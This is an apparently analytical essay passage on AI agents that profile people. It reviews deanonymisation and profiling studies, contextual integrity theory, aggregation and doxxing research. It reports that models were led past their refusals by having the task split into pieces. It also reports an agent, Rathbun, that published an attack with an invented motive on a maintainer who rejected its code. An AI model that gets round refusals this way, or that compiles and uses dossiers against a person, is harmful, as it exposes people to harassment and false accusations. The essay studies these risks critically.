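Paleka and colleagues gave their agent each volunteer's name and enough information to tell that person from others with the same name. According to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian report on the study, the agent could use social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. People in a leaked database never chose to make their details public, but anyone can query these services, so some of what the agent found was public only in the sense that a stranger could buy it.

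To compare the agent with humans, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent worked on the same 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships, homes and other details of their lives. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. Antipov reports that they scored 55% on average, after about four hours' work costing $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, and with an average budget of $70 it reached 78%. It answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

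The investigators could use AI services too, which makes the autonomous agent's result more striking. But the rules barred them from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or using records that exist only offline, which is much of what a good investigator is paid to do. The test also covered only seven people, with about a dozen questions on each, so one unusually well-documented person could move the overall score by several points. The cost difference is harder to dismiss, because even if the agent needed three times the budget to match the investigators on other people, it would still cost about a sixth as much.

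Antipov reports that in the other, larger part of the study, the agent compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. The volunteers rated their accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average and found a median of 11 items surprising. Among the volunteers, 27% rated the potential harm from disclosure as high, and 12% doubted that a human specialist could have compiled such a detailed file.

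About 80% of the volunteers reacted strongly to at least one item, but the two reports describe the reaction differently. Antipov says they thought the item would be extremely hard to find, while 凤凰网 says it shocked them. The first is a judgement of the agent's skill and the second is closer to a measure of distress, so the figure is weak evidence of either skill or distress.

The questionnaire also asked whether AI assistants should do this kind of profiling. 凤凰网 reports that 42% of participants thought assistants should usually refuse and 14% thought they should usually help, leaving a large group with neither view. Participants had agreed to let an AI investigate them, so they may have been more comfortable with profiling than most people, although having just read what it found may have made them less comfortable. The question was about profiling in general, and people might answer differently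 about a tenant trying to recover a deposit.

### Profiles for under three dollars

Chen and colleagues ran a simpler agent on a much smaller budget. Their first test used 30 randomly chosen first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. Two annotators checked every web address and fact by hand. The table gives the averages per person for IcebergExplorer with four models and for three humans who did the same task.

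| Who compiled the profile | Facts found | Facts correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 Coder | 19 | 78% | 2 minutes |
| Three humans | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The people Chen and colleagues call experts were doctoral students in computer science. They stopped at 15 facts and got all of them right. The result shows that an agent collects far more facts than a careful amateur in a similar time, but makes more mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about professionals than Paleka and colleagues' comparison is.

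The study's best-known figures, over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, combine results from different models. The cost is an estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person. GPT-4o was fast enough and nearly as accurate, but it refused almost a third of the time.

The second test involved 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the results. With GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts about each of them in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts. They confirmed only 70% of the web addresses, whereas more than 99% were correct in the first test. Academics have official pages under their full names, and it is probably harder to tell which pages belong to an ordinary person. Three-quarters of the volunteers found information published without their consent.

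Half the people in the two tests were academics, whose work requires them to publish, so Chen and colleagues accept that their results may be an upper limit on how exposed most people are. But the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents search for longer and reason better, so the results could also understate exposure. Paleka and colleagues' results from December 2026 are a better guide to what current agents can do.

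### Refusals that depended on the product

Chen and colleagues also recorded how often each model declined to profile the academics. They made the requests without web search, with search, with search and extended reasoning, through the developers' "deep research" products, and through IcebergExplorer. A dash means they report no result.

| Model | No search | Search | Search and reasoning | Deep research | IcebergExplorer |
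|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | – | 3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Several models refused most often without search, when they had almost no information about these people and could do the least damage. In that mode, DeepSeek, which never refused, got none of its facts right. Once the models could search and find real information, they stopped refusing. The search tool may not be the only reason, because Chen and colleagues used the developers' programming interfaces for the mode without search and the developers' websites for the modes with it.

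Google's deep research product refused all 30 requests, but the model behind it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused only 3% of the time when IcebergExplorer gave it the work in pieces. Lermen's *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a plain-language account of the earlier study, explains that summarising a profile or ranking a list of candidates looks like normal use when a model sees only that step.

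Chen and colleagues then added an instruction telling the models not to help profile private individuals or infer sensitive facts about them. It had no effect on three of the four models at any stage. The fourth, GPT-4o, resisted in 7% of cases at one stage, but that figure overstates its resistance because it counts garbled output as a success. Hidden text on a person's own web page, meant to confuse an agent that reads it, worked in at most 0.23% of cases.

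### Errors, and why a dispute makes them worse

In Paleka and colleagues' study, 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier, though most claims were right. Antipov reports that a detailed check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the claims to be false, while another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. Some mistakes were funny, such as when the agent took a family cat's Facebook account for that of the volunteer's sister. In a more serious case, the agent wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, a charge the participant said could end a career, according to 凤凰网. The outlet adds that 13% of the false statements in the check could have caused serious harm.

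A 3% error rate might be low enough for someone preparing for a business meeting, but a reader in a dispute is looking for damaging material, and errors make up a much larger share of that. At that rate, a file with 1,000 claims contains 30 false ones. If 13% of those are seriously harmful, that makes about four. If one in a hundred of the true claims is equally harmful, that adds about ten. A hostile reader who picks out everything damaging then has 14 items, nearly 30% of them false. The share rises if the subject has little to hide. With only two damaging truths in Prewett's file, about four of the six claims used against him would be false.

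Accuracy also varied by subject in Chen and colleagues' first test. Claims about accomplishments were 97% correct, but those about personality, values and beliefs were only 52% correct on average, ranging from 21% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for GPT-4o. It is also hard to see how an annotator could verify a stranger's values from web pages. Someone in a quarrel is more likely to want claims about the other person's character than a list of awards. Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh followed this pattern, counting merged code accurately but inventing an account of his insecurity.

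The accurate items make the false ones more believable. If 3% of the claims in a file are false and a reader checks ten at random, there is a 74% chance that all ten will be correct. The reader would then reasonably trust the rest of the file, including its false claims. A long dossier with photographs and sources also looks carefully researched. The volunteers could catch errors because they were reading about themselves, but Marsh could not recognise a false statement about Prewett's past and would have less reason than usual to doubt it.

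Mistaken identity is worse than a single false claim, because everything the agent finds afterwards may be true of someone else. If it confuses Prewett with a bankrupt man with the same name, its next searches will turn up that man's creditors and court cases, and each result will seem to confirm the last. Lermen and colleagues measured how often this happens when an agent tries to connect anonymous accounts with real people. In their tests on matching accounts, the best methods found up to 68% of the true matches when tuned so that 90% of the proposed matches were right, which means one in ten pointed to the wrong person. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reports a similar false positive rate, about 10%, for an agent that tried to identify 338 Hacker News users at a cost of one to four dollars each.

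One wrong match in ten may be an excellent result for a researcher. But suppose Prewett's firm receives an anonymous review accusing it of keeping deposits, and uses an agent to find out which tenant wrote it. If the agent picks the wrong tenant, the firm may refuse a reference or a renewal to someone who has never complained and doesn't know there is a dispute.

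## Contextual integrity and the claim that public facts are fair game

The easiest objections to a file on an opponent are that it contains wrong names or false claims. A file can still raise a privacy objection when every fact in it is true, concerns the right person and comes from a page anyone can open. Rathbun's persona file treated such facts as "fair game", and many people who have never configured an agent would agree. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, has argued against this view since the 1990s. Her theory of contextual integrity explains how passing on a public fact can violate someone's privacy, and why it usually doesn't.

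### The five parameters

Nissenbaum introduced the term "contextual integrity" in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) and developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She starts by observing that people share personal information all the time and object only when it goes somewhere it shouldn't. They describe symptoms to a doctor, debts to a loan officer and romances to a close friend, and they would be uneasy if the loan officer asked about the romances. Each setting has norms, mostly unwritten, about what people may learn there and pass on. Public places have such norms too. Zimmer (2005) quotes her in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* as saying that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow".

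In the 2004 article, Nissenbaum divided these norms into two kinds. Norms of appropriateness concern which information belongs in a setting, and norms of distribution concern where it may go next. By the time of the book, she was describing every norm with five parameters:

- The subject is the person the information is about.
- The sender passes it on.
- The recipient gets it.
- The information type is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis or a salary.
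- The transmission principle is the condition under which the sender passes it on, such as in confidence or for one purpose.

Suppose a family doctor sends a patient's blood results to a specialist in confidence. If the doctor sends the same results to the patient's employer instead, the change of recipient alone is enough for a breach. Asking whether it is all right to share someone's home address leaves out parameters such as the recipient, and the question has no answer until someone supplies them. The parameters are concrete enough that researchers have built tests for AI models around them.

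The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Nissenbaum's examples, in book extracts hosted by Internet2, include confidentiality, reciprocity (each side learns about the other), desert, entitlement, compulsion and need. Marsh needs to know who holds her deposit and is probably entitled to know. Either principle would support a search of the company register, but neither would support finding out where Prewett spends his Saturday mornings. Consent is also listed, but only as one of many principles. Nissenbaum denies that privacy is a right to control information about oneself, so Marsh's agent doesn't need Prewett's permission to read a tribunal decision about his firm.

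### From a breach to a verdict

The book sets out a nine-step procedure for judging a new practice. The assessor first describes the practice as a set of information flows, names the setting, and identifies the people involved and the transmission principles. The assessor then compares the flows with the setting's entrenched norms, which people already follow and expect others to follow. A significant departure from those norms is a prima facie breach and creates a presumption against the practice.

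In the second stage, the assessor asks whether anything overcomes that presumption. The assessor weighs the general moral concerns of harm, freedom, fairness and the balance of power, and also considers the purposes of the setting. Doctors, for example, owe their patients confidentiality but must report certain diseases to public health officials. Reporting departs from the ordinary norm because it sends the diagnosis to a new recipient under compulsion. Nissenbaum accepts it because it serves the purpose of medicine, a reason she distinguishes from simply trading the patient's interests against everyone else's.

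Without the second stage, every new use of an agent would be wrong merely because it was new. An agent might find a tenant three old tribunal decisions that only a solicitor would once have bothered to look for. But tribunals publish decisions partly so that people can see how they treat similar cases, and the agent helps the tenant see this.

### One fact in three flows

Rathbun counted at least seven performance improvements by Shambaugh that Matplotlib had merged. A contributor could cite an earlier change from a record like this in a pull request to show how the project measured a similar speed-up. The contributor could also use the record to complain to the people who run the project that it accepts small speed-ups from some contributors and refuses them from others. Or the contributor could add personal details from elsewhere on the web and publish the result as evidence of the maintainer's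 bad character. Rathbun's post combined the complaint about unequal treatment with an attack on Shambaugh's character.

| Parameter | Technical review | Complaint about policy | Attack on character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The maintainer as a programmer | The maintainer as someone who applies the rules | The maintainer as a private person |
| Sender | The contributor | The contributor | The contributor |
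| Recipient | People reviewing the change | People who run the project | Anyone who reads the post or searches for the name |
| Information type | Merged code and its measurements | The same, with the reasons for each decision | The same code, with personal details and guesses about motives |
| Transmission principle | To judge whether this change is good | To have a rule applied evenly | To shame the maintainer or force a different decision |

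Quoting the project's history in a technical review follows the norm. The project keeps that history public so that people can understand and improve the code, and review is an ordinary way to do that.

The complaint uses almost the same information and has much the same audience, so the main changes are to the transmission principle and the maintainer's role. The role matters because the parameters cover people in particular capacities, as Nissenbaum explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). Projects differ on whether such a complaint belongs in the pull request, in a private email or with a steering committee, so it might count as a small departure from the norms. But the second stage favours the complaint, because a project that relies on volunteers has an interest in treating them evenly, and someone who can turn work away should expect questions about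 those decisions.

A fair complaint also has to include the maintainer's stated reason, which Rathbun's comparison left out. Contextual integrity is a poor guide here, because a misleading comparison can spread through the same channels as an honest one. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Lisa Austin's related objection that terms such as harassment, defamation and negligent misstatement describe some misuses of information more precisely than contextual norms do.

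The attack comes from the same sender, but the audience grows from a few dozen people who care about plotting software to anyone who ever looks up the maintainer, including future employers. The information now includes matters unconnected with the code, and its purpose is to hurt the maintainer. The merged changes are exactly as public as they were in the technical review. The attack is hard to justify at the second stage, because a volunteer project needs people who are willing to say no, and the complaint already provides whatever accountability the contributor is owed.

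Changing only the recipient can be enough to violate contextual integrity. Suppose the contributor sends the measured complaint, word for word, to the maintainer's employer. The text contains no personal details or insults, but the employer has no part in running the project, and its only relevant power is over the maintainer's livelihood.

### The case for fair game

Nissenbaum presents the opposing argument in the 1998 paper, where she calls it the "knock-down" argument because it has so often ended the discussion. If you walk through town in a red sweater, you can't expect people to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it. You chose to show it, and a rule against mentioning it would restrict other people's freedom for the sake of a fact you made no effort to protect. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *California v. Greenwood*, when it let the police search rubbish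 a man had put out for collection.

Anderson argues in *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* (2012) that this freedom matters most to people with little power. In June 2010 a bystander filmed a Seattle police officer punching a teenager during a stop for jaywalking. The official copy of the video had more than 1.7 million views by January 2011. The video set off a public argument about race and police violence, and the city reviewed its arrest tactics. Thirty years earlier, few people would have heard about the punch, and some of them would have doubted it.

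Authorities in several states have used wiretapping laws against people who filmed the police. A Maryland motorcyclist who posted a video of an officer drawing a gun on him faced up to 16 years in prison before a judge dismissed the charges. Officials who want to stop criticism will readily use a rule against sharing what happens in public.

Anderson's argument extends beyond officials. Anderson thinks privacy scholars rely on stories about a few humiliated individuals and leave out what everyone else gains from knowing the truth. Anderson weighs the loss of dignity and the chilling of thought against those gains, and concludes that exposure should probably win in all but a few special cases. The argument doesn't depend on the constitutional right to free speech.

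Another version of the argument is about reputation. A person's reputation is what other people think of them, so nobody can own theirs, and a right to control it would be a right to control what others say and hear. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Anderson cites, would let people restrict accurate information about themselves in only a few circumstances. Someone who wants more control than that may want others to deal with them based on an edited record.

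In a dispute, the stronger side often already has a file on the other. Prewett's firm probably saw Marsh's payslips, bank details and references before it gave her the keys. If she isn't allowed to look into the firm or the man who manages it, the firm keeps an advantage that has nothing to do with who is right about the deposit.

These arguments justify a good deal. Shambaugh helps decide what goes into very widely used software, and anyone whose work he turns away should be free to name him, quote his decisions, compare them and be rude about them. A good theory of privacy has to allow this, and contextual integrity does, since it permits the first two flows. It also permits Anderson's police videos, which show the public how an officer used public power.

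But people who call public facts fair game usually also mean that because anyone may repeat each fact, anyone may collect all of them, combine them and use them for any purpose. That conclusion doesn't follow from the red sweater example.

### Aggregation

Daniel Solove is the best-known critic of the idea that harmless facts remain harmless in combination. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2005), he set out to replace vague talk of "privacy" with a list of 16 specific activities that cause problems. He lists aggregation separately from disclosure because combined data "can reveal new facts about a person that she did not expect", as quoted in Open Rights Group's summary of the article.

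This makes aggregation a separate problem, because it can happen without anyone disclosing anything. It also shows where the fair-game argument is weak. No page stated where Prewett would be on Saturday morning, so calling his whereabouts "already public" confuses the public facts with the conclusion drawn from them.

On his blog, TeachPrivacy (2024), Solove returns to an image from his first book, in which bits of information form a portrait of a person as dots form a picture in a Seurat painting. In the same book, he argued that commentators worried too much about Orwell's *1984*, in which the state watches everyone, and too little about Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man is helpless before an organisation that holds a dossier on him. Solove had large bureaucracies in mind, but Prewett would be in a similar position if an angry former tenant held the dossier.

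But combining facts is also how people think, and historians, detectives and journalists do it for a living. Marsh's agent did it when it compared the three tribunal decisions. Aggregation can't be wrong in itself, and Open Rights Group acknowledges in its summary that it may serve good purposes. *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues more broadly that privacy scholars have given up defining their subject and so struggle to explain why a particular problem belongs under privacy.

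Nissenbaum's parameters help separate the good cases from the bad ones. Combining facts produces a new piece of information with its own type, and one can ask whether this recipient should have it for this purpose. A tenant reclaiming a deposit has a clear use for the firm's pattern of deductions, but not for its manager's weekend movements.

### Purpose and audience

Nissenbaum replies that the knock-down argument rests on an equivocation about what people have agreed to. Shoppers accept that others in the supermarket will see what is in their trolleys, but they have not agreed to let someone record the contents, sell the list and combine it with other lists to predict or manipulate their behaviour. She distinguishes exposing something from giving up control over it, and points out that the law already recognises this distinction for creative work, since an author can publish a novel and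 still decide who may reprint it.

The comparison has limits, because copyright protects an author's expression and leaves the underlying facts free for anyone to use. If people controlled facts about themselves the way authors control their expression, a police officer could suppress reports of a punch. Nissenbaum offers intellectual property only as a source of practical mechanisms, and she doesn't endorse the idea that people own information about themselves.

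Chen and colleagues also treat purpose as central. They apply the five parameters to a stranger who uses an agent to profile someone, and they identify the core violation as the breach of a limited-purpose principle. A university announces a scholarship winner to promote itself and congratulate the student, but the stranger uses the announcement to work out who the student is, where they live and what they are like.

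Taken alone, this argument would rule out too much, because people rightly use public information for unforeseen purposes all the time. The firm's lawyers, for example, did not expect its tribunal defeats to help Leila Marsh. Nissenbaum also worries, more narrowly, that a profile can be used to target people as the means to someone else's end. This worry fits disputes better. An agent that looks for signs of a maintainer's insecurity is treating him as a means.

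Who learns a fact matters even when nobody combines it with other facts. Nissenbaum borrows an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, in which a woman is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality private from her family and colleagues in Sacramento. Hundreds of people have seen her march through public streets, so someone who told her family would be repeating a true and public fact, but could still do her serious harm.

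The US Supreme Court made a similar point in a case about FBI criminal records. The judgment, as quoted by Open Rights Group, found a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Hartzog (2017) goes further in *The Public Information Fallacy*, denying that "public" is an established and objective category. Rathbun's persona file treated the label as permission, which Hartzog argues often happens in practice.

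None of this refutes Anderson's case for filming the police. Most of Anderson's examples involve a single recording or post, where it makes sense to weigh the harm of exposure against the benefit. But in a dossier of several hundred items, a few relevant ones may provide nearly all the benefit while the others cause nearly all the harm. Weighing the file as a whole would let someone justify including the photographs of Prewett's children because the tribunal decisions are useful.

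### Unsettled and conflicting norms

Contextual integrity works best where people broadly agree on how to behave, as they do in a doctor's surgery. Open-source projects have no settled norm for what an agent may look up about a volunteer who has rejected its code. Diamantis explains that the theory's supporters usually deal with a new setting by comparing it to a similar, older one. For example, they have compared web search to a public library, where readers can expect their borrowing history to stay confidential.

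Diamantis took a child to get a library card and had to hand over a driving licence first. If Google resembles a library, it could argue that everyone must identify themselves before searching, which privacy advocates would strongly oppose. Google might also reject the comparison and describe its users as consumers of its services. Diamantis thinks several such descriptions may be accurate yet impossible to reconcile.

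A pull request has the same problem because it resembles a job application, a journal submission and an offer to help at a club. A job applicant may look up the interviewer's career, but an author often isn't supposed to know who the reviewers were. These comparisons give different answers about whether a rejected contributor may name the maintainer in a public complaint, but none of them would let the contributor investigate the maintainer's family or home life.

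Norms can also conflict within a single document. Suppose one of the tribunal decisions mentions that Prewett missed an inspection because he was ill. Tribunals publish their reasons so that others can check them, but customers don't normally discuss a manager's health. Marsh's agent can usually respect both norms by citing the decision without mentioning the illness, but not if her own claim depends on the same missed inspection. Nissenbaum, as Diamantis quotes her, knows no way to handle such conflicts except case by case, and accepts that some may be intractable.

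The second stage is even looser. It brings in values such as freedom, security, efficiency and democracy, and Diamantis objects that the theory doesn't rank them. Diamantis is writing about courts, and fears that such an open-ended test will favour companies with expensive lawyers. A related concern is that an agent judging its own conduct can produce a fluent argument for almost anything. Rathbun described the closed pull request as discrimination, and on that description its attack was a defence of equality. An agent in a dispute is therefore safer comparing a flow with what people already accept than deciding for itself that a breach is justified.

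### The pull of existing practice

Nissenbaum concedes that the first stage is "inherently conservative". It counts any departure from entrenched practice as a problem, so it can protect bad customs. In 1980, people involved in a violent street arrest could expect few others to see it. A bystander with a camera upset that expectation, and only the second stage can explain why this was good.

Gradual change is harder to deal with. If people start using agents to profile everyone they meet, others will come to expect it and may then judge the next practice by that new norm. Diamantis argues that companies could exploit this by moving towards an unacceptable practice in steps too small for anyone to challenge. Court decisions would make the problem worse, because a company that loses can return with a slightly different product, but when a judge wrongly allows a practice, people get used to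 it and the mistake becomes permanent.

Nissenbaum anticipated part of this in 1998. She wrote that if the norms were mere convention, critics could answer that people will eventually accept surveillance. She therefore argued that at least some norms protect something of independent value. Following the philosopher James Rachels, she pointed to people's ability to have different relationships by letting different people know different things. A maintainer's ability to be a colleague to contributors and a parent at home is worth protecting, however common profiling becomes. Diamantis argues that the theory's supporters know about the gradual erosion of norms but have yet to answer the problem. It is pressing for agents because profiling has become easy so quickly, and because the people Chen and colleagues surveyed already disagreed about whether profiling from public data is an invasion.

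### Whether private reading is a flow

In each flow so far, someone has learned something from the agent. But an agent may read ten pages about Prewett, save its conclusions and tell nobody. Nissenbaum (2007) describes contextual integrity as an account of privacy in terms of the "transfer of personal information", and says that she does not propose it as a full definition of privacy. If nothing leaves the agent, there may seem to be no flow to judge.

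Fetching a page is a transfer, though, from a website to whoever runs the agent. The 2004 article's abstract applies the theory to gathering information as well as disseminating it. A page's contents often reach more recipients when an agent reads it than when a person does. The text may go to the company that provides the model, and a summary may go into a memory file that the operator can open months later.

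Still, anyone can read a public page, including people the subject dislikes, so the recipient is rarely the problem. Any breach must involve the transmission principle, and others can't easily see a reader's purpose. The firm could not reasonably complain about someone reading Prewett's staff page out of spite.

Inference fits the theory least well. When the agent works out where Prewett will be on Saturday, nobody has sent it that information, so there is no flow until the agent reports it to Marsh. An agent acting for itself, as Rathbun may have been, can use what it infers without reporting to anyone. Solove's category of aggregation covers this case better because it concerns what someone does with information, whether or not they pass it on.

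Others would deny that a secret file does any harm. In *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, Calo divides privacy harm into a subjective kind, the unwelcome sense of being observed, and an objective kind, in which someone uses information about a person against them. If Prewett never learns of the file and nobody uses it, he suffers neither. On this view the file is only a risk to him, and the seriousness of that risk depends on who holds the file and what they want.

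In a dispute, a person who holds a file on the other party may already want to hurt them. Nissenbaum recalls the murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, whose killer had traced her through driver's licence records. People were angry about the lookup as well as the murder, and Congress later restricted the sale of such records. The lookup had made nothing public, and Schaeffer had no chance to object to it.

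## What a file on an opponent is used for: exposure, discredit and threats

Someone who holds a file on an opponent can publish the person's address, which lets strangers reach them, or publish embarrassing facts, which makes other people trust them less. The holder can also threaten to publish the material unless the person gives way. A single file on Colin Prewett could serve all three purposes, but each would use different items from it and do different damage.

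### What doxxing takes from its victim

Of Douglas's three types of doxxing, deanonymising takes away the victim's anonymity, targeting makes them easier to find, and delegitimising takes away their credibility.

Doxxers rely on proof in all these cases. Douglas considers it gossip to tell people that someone wore a pink tutu to a funeral, but doxxing to post the photograph, because others can check it. An agent's dossier is useful for doxxing because it often includes the links and pictures behind its claims.

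A real name makes it easier to find an address, and an address lets people send unwanted deliveries, turn up at the door or send armed police there by falsely reporting violence (swatting). Douglas observes that targeting gives people the means to harass someone and delegitimising gives them a supposed motive. The game developer Zoe Quinn suffered both in the harassment campaign known as GamerGate. A former boyfriend posted an account of their failed relationship, and others released Quinn's personal details and abused her for a long time afterwards.

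The way someone presents a fact can also turn it into targeting. From 1997, a website called the Nuremberg Files listed American doctors who performed abortions, with personal details about them and their families. Some of the information, such as clinic addresses, was already public, but its presentation on the site encouraged people to harass the doctors. If Leila Marsh's agent posted Prewett's Saturday fixtures beside a complaint about her deposit, the post would encourage harassment in the same way.

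### Discredit without a secret

Someone with no anonymity or obscurity left can still lose credibility. Scott Shambaugh worked under his own name, and none of the accounts describes Rathbun revealing where Shambaugh lived. Rathbun's attack on his character is closest to delegitimising doxxing. Douglas lists evidence of hypocrisy as an example of this kind of doxxing, and hypocrisy was one of Rathbun's main charges.

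The term "doxxing" fits imperfectly, because Douglas reserves it for private information. Shambaugh's merged code on GitHub was already public under his name, so only the personal details the agent brought from elsewhere could count as doxxing, and then only if they were obscure. In the rest of the post, the agent tried to discredit him with public facts and invented motives.

Discredit is therefore a separate harm from exposure, because it makes others less likely to believe a person rather than making the person easier to reach. Someone whose address is online can at least ask a site to remove it or take precautions at home, but someone who has been discredited has to persuade readers they can't identify. Douglas borrows the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks's term "virtual captivity" for the worry that everyone the victim deals with may have seen the material. This worry alone can make people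 withdraw from social life.

Accurate documents can discredit someone unfairly. Douglas retells a case from the researcher danah boyd, in which a young man wrote in a college application that he wanted to leave his gang-ridden community. An admissions officer found gang insignia on his MySpace page and asked boyd why he would lie. Boyd replied that people there had to display such symbols to survive, so the page didn't contradict the application. The page was real and belonged to the applicant, so checking each fact in a dossier against its source wouldn't catch this kind of mistake. Asking the subject might, but someone who compiles a file in secret can't ask.

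Discrediting an opponent is especially useful in a dispute, most of all to the side with the weaker case, because it gives the audience a reason to ignore the opponent's argument. If readers believe that a maintainer rejected code because he felt threatened, they have less reason to consider the explanation he gave.

### What doxxers post, and why

*Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues, 2017) was the first large quantitative study of doxxing. The researchers collected 1,737,887 text files over six weeks in summer 2016 and seven weeks the following winter. The files came from the text-sharing site Pastebin and, in the second period, from forums on 4chan and 8chan as well. Software trained on known examples flagged 5,530 files, or 0.3%, as doxxing. In testing, about one in five of the files it flagged was not doxxing. The researchers then read a random sample of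 464 flagged files.

Of these, 90% gave an address, 61% a phone number and 51% information about the victim's family. Only 1% contained criminal records, which might show wrongdoing. Most doxxers in this sample were telling others how to reach the victim. Of the victims, 82% were male. Their average age was about 22, and the youngest was 10.

Most files contained no explanation. Where doxxers gave a reason, Snyder and colleagues sorted it into four groups:

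| Stated motive | Files | Share of all 464 | Share of files with a motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice (the victim had wronged someone else) | 68 | 14.7% | 52% |
| Revenge (the victim had wronged the doxxer) | 52 | 11.2% | 39% |
| Competition (to show off skill) | 7 | 1.5% | 5% |
| Politics | 5 | 1.1% | 4% |

These counts add up to 28.4% of the files, but the paper's text gives the share with a discernible motive as 19.2%, so the percentages are approximate.

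Revenge is the category closest to a dispute. It included doxxers who accused the victim of "stealing" a partner or of seeking too much attention in a forum. The justice category included the doxxing of alleged scammers and of people who had worked with the police. About nine in ten of the doxxers who gave a reason claimed that the victim had done something wrong. Nobody checked those claims, and the doxxers who gave no reason may have had different motives.

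The study can't show how often disputes lead to doxxing, because it began with published files rather than with disputes. It would also miss a file that a landlord emails to other landlords, or that a former partner sends to an employer.

Snyder and colleagues measured the effects by monitoring the social media accounts named in the files. In the summer, 17% of 87 Instagram accounts closed or became more private, compared with 0.1% of 13,392 accounts chosen at random. On Facebook the figure was 22% of 191 accounts. By the winter, after Instagram had introduced filters for abusive comments and Facebook had changed how it ranked posts, the figures had fallen to 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Across all the networks, more than a third of the moves towards privacy came within a day of the file's appearance, and 91% within a week.

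The comparison with random accounts probably exaggerates the effect, since abandoned accounts rarely change their settings. The later fall may also have other causes, because the two samples contained different victims from different months. But the changes came so quickly that many victims were probably reacting to the file. A doxxer in a quarrel may be aiming to drive the other person out of public view.

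Snyder and colleagues also report that some services would compile a victim's name, address and accounts for as little as $5, so basic dossiers were already cheap a decade ago.

Little research has been done since then. *Doxxing*, a scoping review (a survey of what a field has studied), covered only about 13 studies, three of them purely theoretical, and judged Douglas's typology the most sophisticated available. *Doxing: A Literature Review* (Molas, 2025) set out where scholars agree and disagree on what doxxing is, when it is ethical and when it is legal, and added interviews about how pro-Russian combatants dox people on Ukraine's side.

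### Can exposure be justified?

Douglas thinks some doxxing is justified, but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. The information must concern something that affects the public's welfare, and the publisher may release only what is needed to establish the wrongdoing. He rejects targeting altogether because it deliberately increases the risk of physical harm.

A common defence of unmasking is that it stops an abuser. In 2012 the blog Gawker named the man behind "Violentacrez", a Reddit moderator involved in forums for voyeuristic photographs of women and sexualised pictures of girls. He admitted that he was Violentacrez. Being named made him stop, and he also lost his job. Douglas accepts that there may be a public interest in limiting hate speech of this kind, but doubts that naming the man was necessary, because Reddit could have deleted the posts and closed the forums.

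Douglas (2020) defends unmasking more firmly than in earlier work. *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech* argues that naming people who spread hate speech is defensible if it is meant to begin deradicalising them through reintegrative shaming, which condemns what people did while leaving them a way back into the community. Douglas intends this defence for liberal democracies and denies that it justifies releasing every kind of identifying information. The defence's weakness is that a publisher who sincerely wants the person to reform can't make thousands of strangers offer a way back.

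Unmasking also does serious harm when it identifies the wrong person. In 2014 *Newsweek* named Dorian Satoshi Nakamoto as Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. He has always denied it, but the story made him widely known anyway. Lermen and colleagues' tests showed that agents make the same kind of mistake. A magazine has editors to catch such errors, but an agent that publishes its first match gives nobody a chance to check it.

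Holding officials accountable is a stronger defence of exposure. Douglas describes how someone anonymously posted the travel expenses of two local government officials in China, which showed that public money had paid for visits to tourist attractions. The documents led to an investigation. Proving the wrongdoing did not require publishing anyone's home address, and investigators could check whether the documents were genuine. An authority could also act on the evidence, which gave the audience an alternative to harassing the officials.

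On a smaller scale, the same reasoning supports publishing a pattern of decisions by a maintainer or a letting firm, but not details of anyone's family or home life. GamerGate's defenders also said they were exposing corruption, in their case in games journalism. According to Douglas, the journalist they accused had never reviewed Quinn's game, and Quinn's personal details could not have proved corruption anyway.

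Self-defence can justify finding something out without justifying publishing it. A person who gets anonymous threats has a strong reason to learn who is sending them, but can usually give the name to the police, a court or the platform. Publishing it brings in a crowd that the victim can't direct or call off. If the identification is wrong, the crowd attacks an innocent person while the real sender carries on. Publication is easier to defend when the authorities have refused to act and other people need a warning, but even then the warning rarely needs to include an address. Rathbun described its attack as fighting back, but it was responding to a closed pull request, which wasn't a threat to anyone.

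As a further safeguard, Douglas proposes that people who unmask others do so under their own names, as the journalists in the Violentacrez and Bitcoin cases did. An agent has no career to lose and no legal liability of its own, so the safeguard works only if its operator can be held responsible. Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous even after coming forward.

### Using the file as a threat

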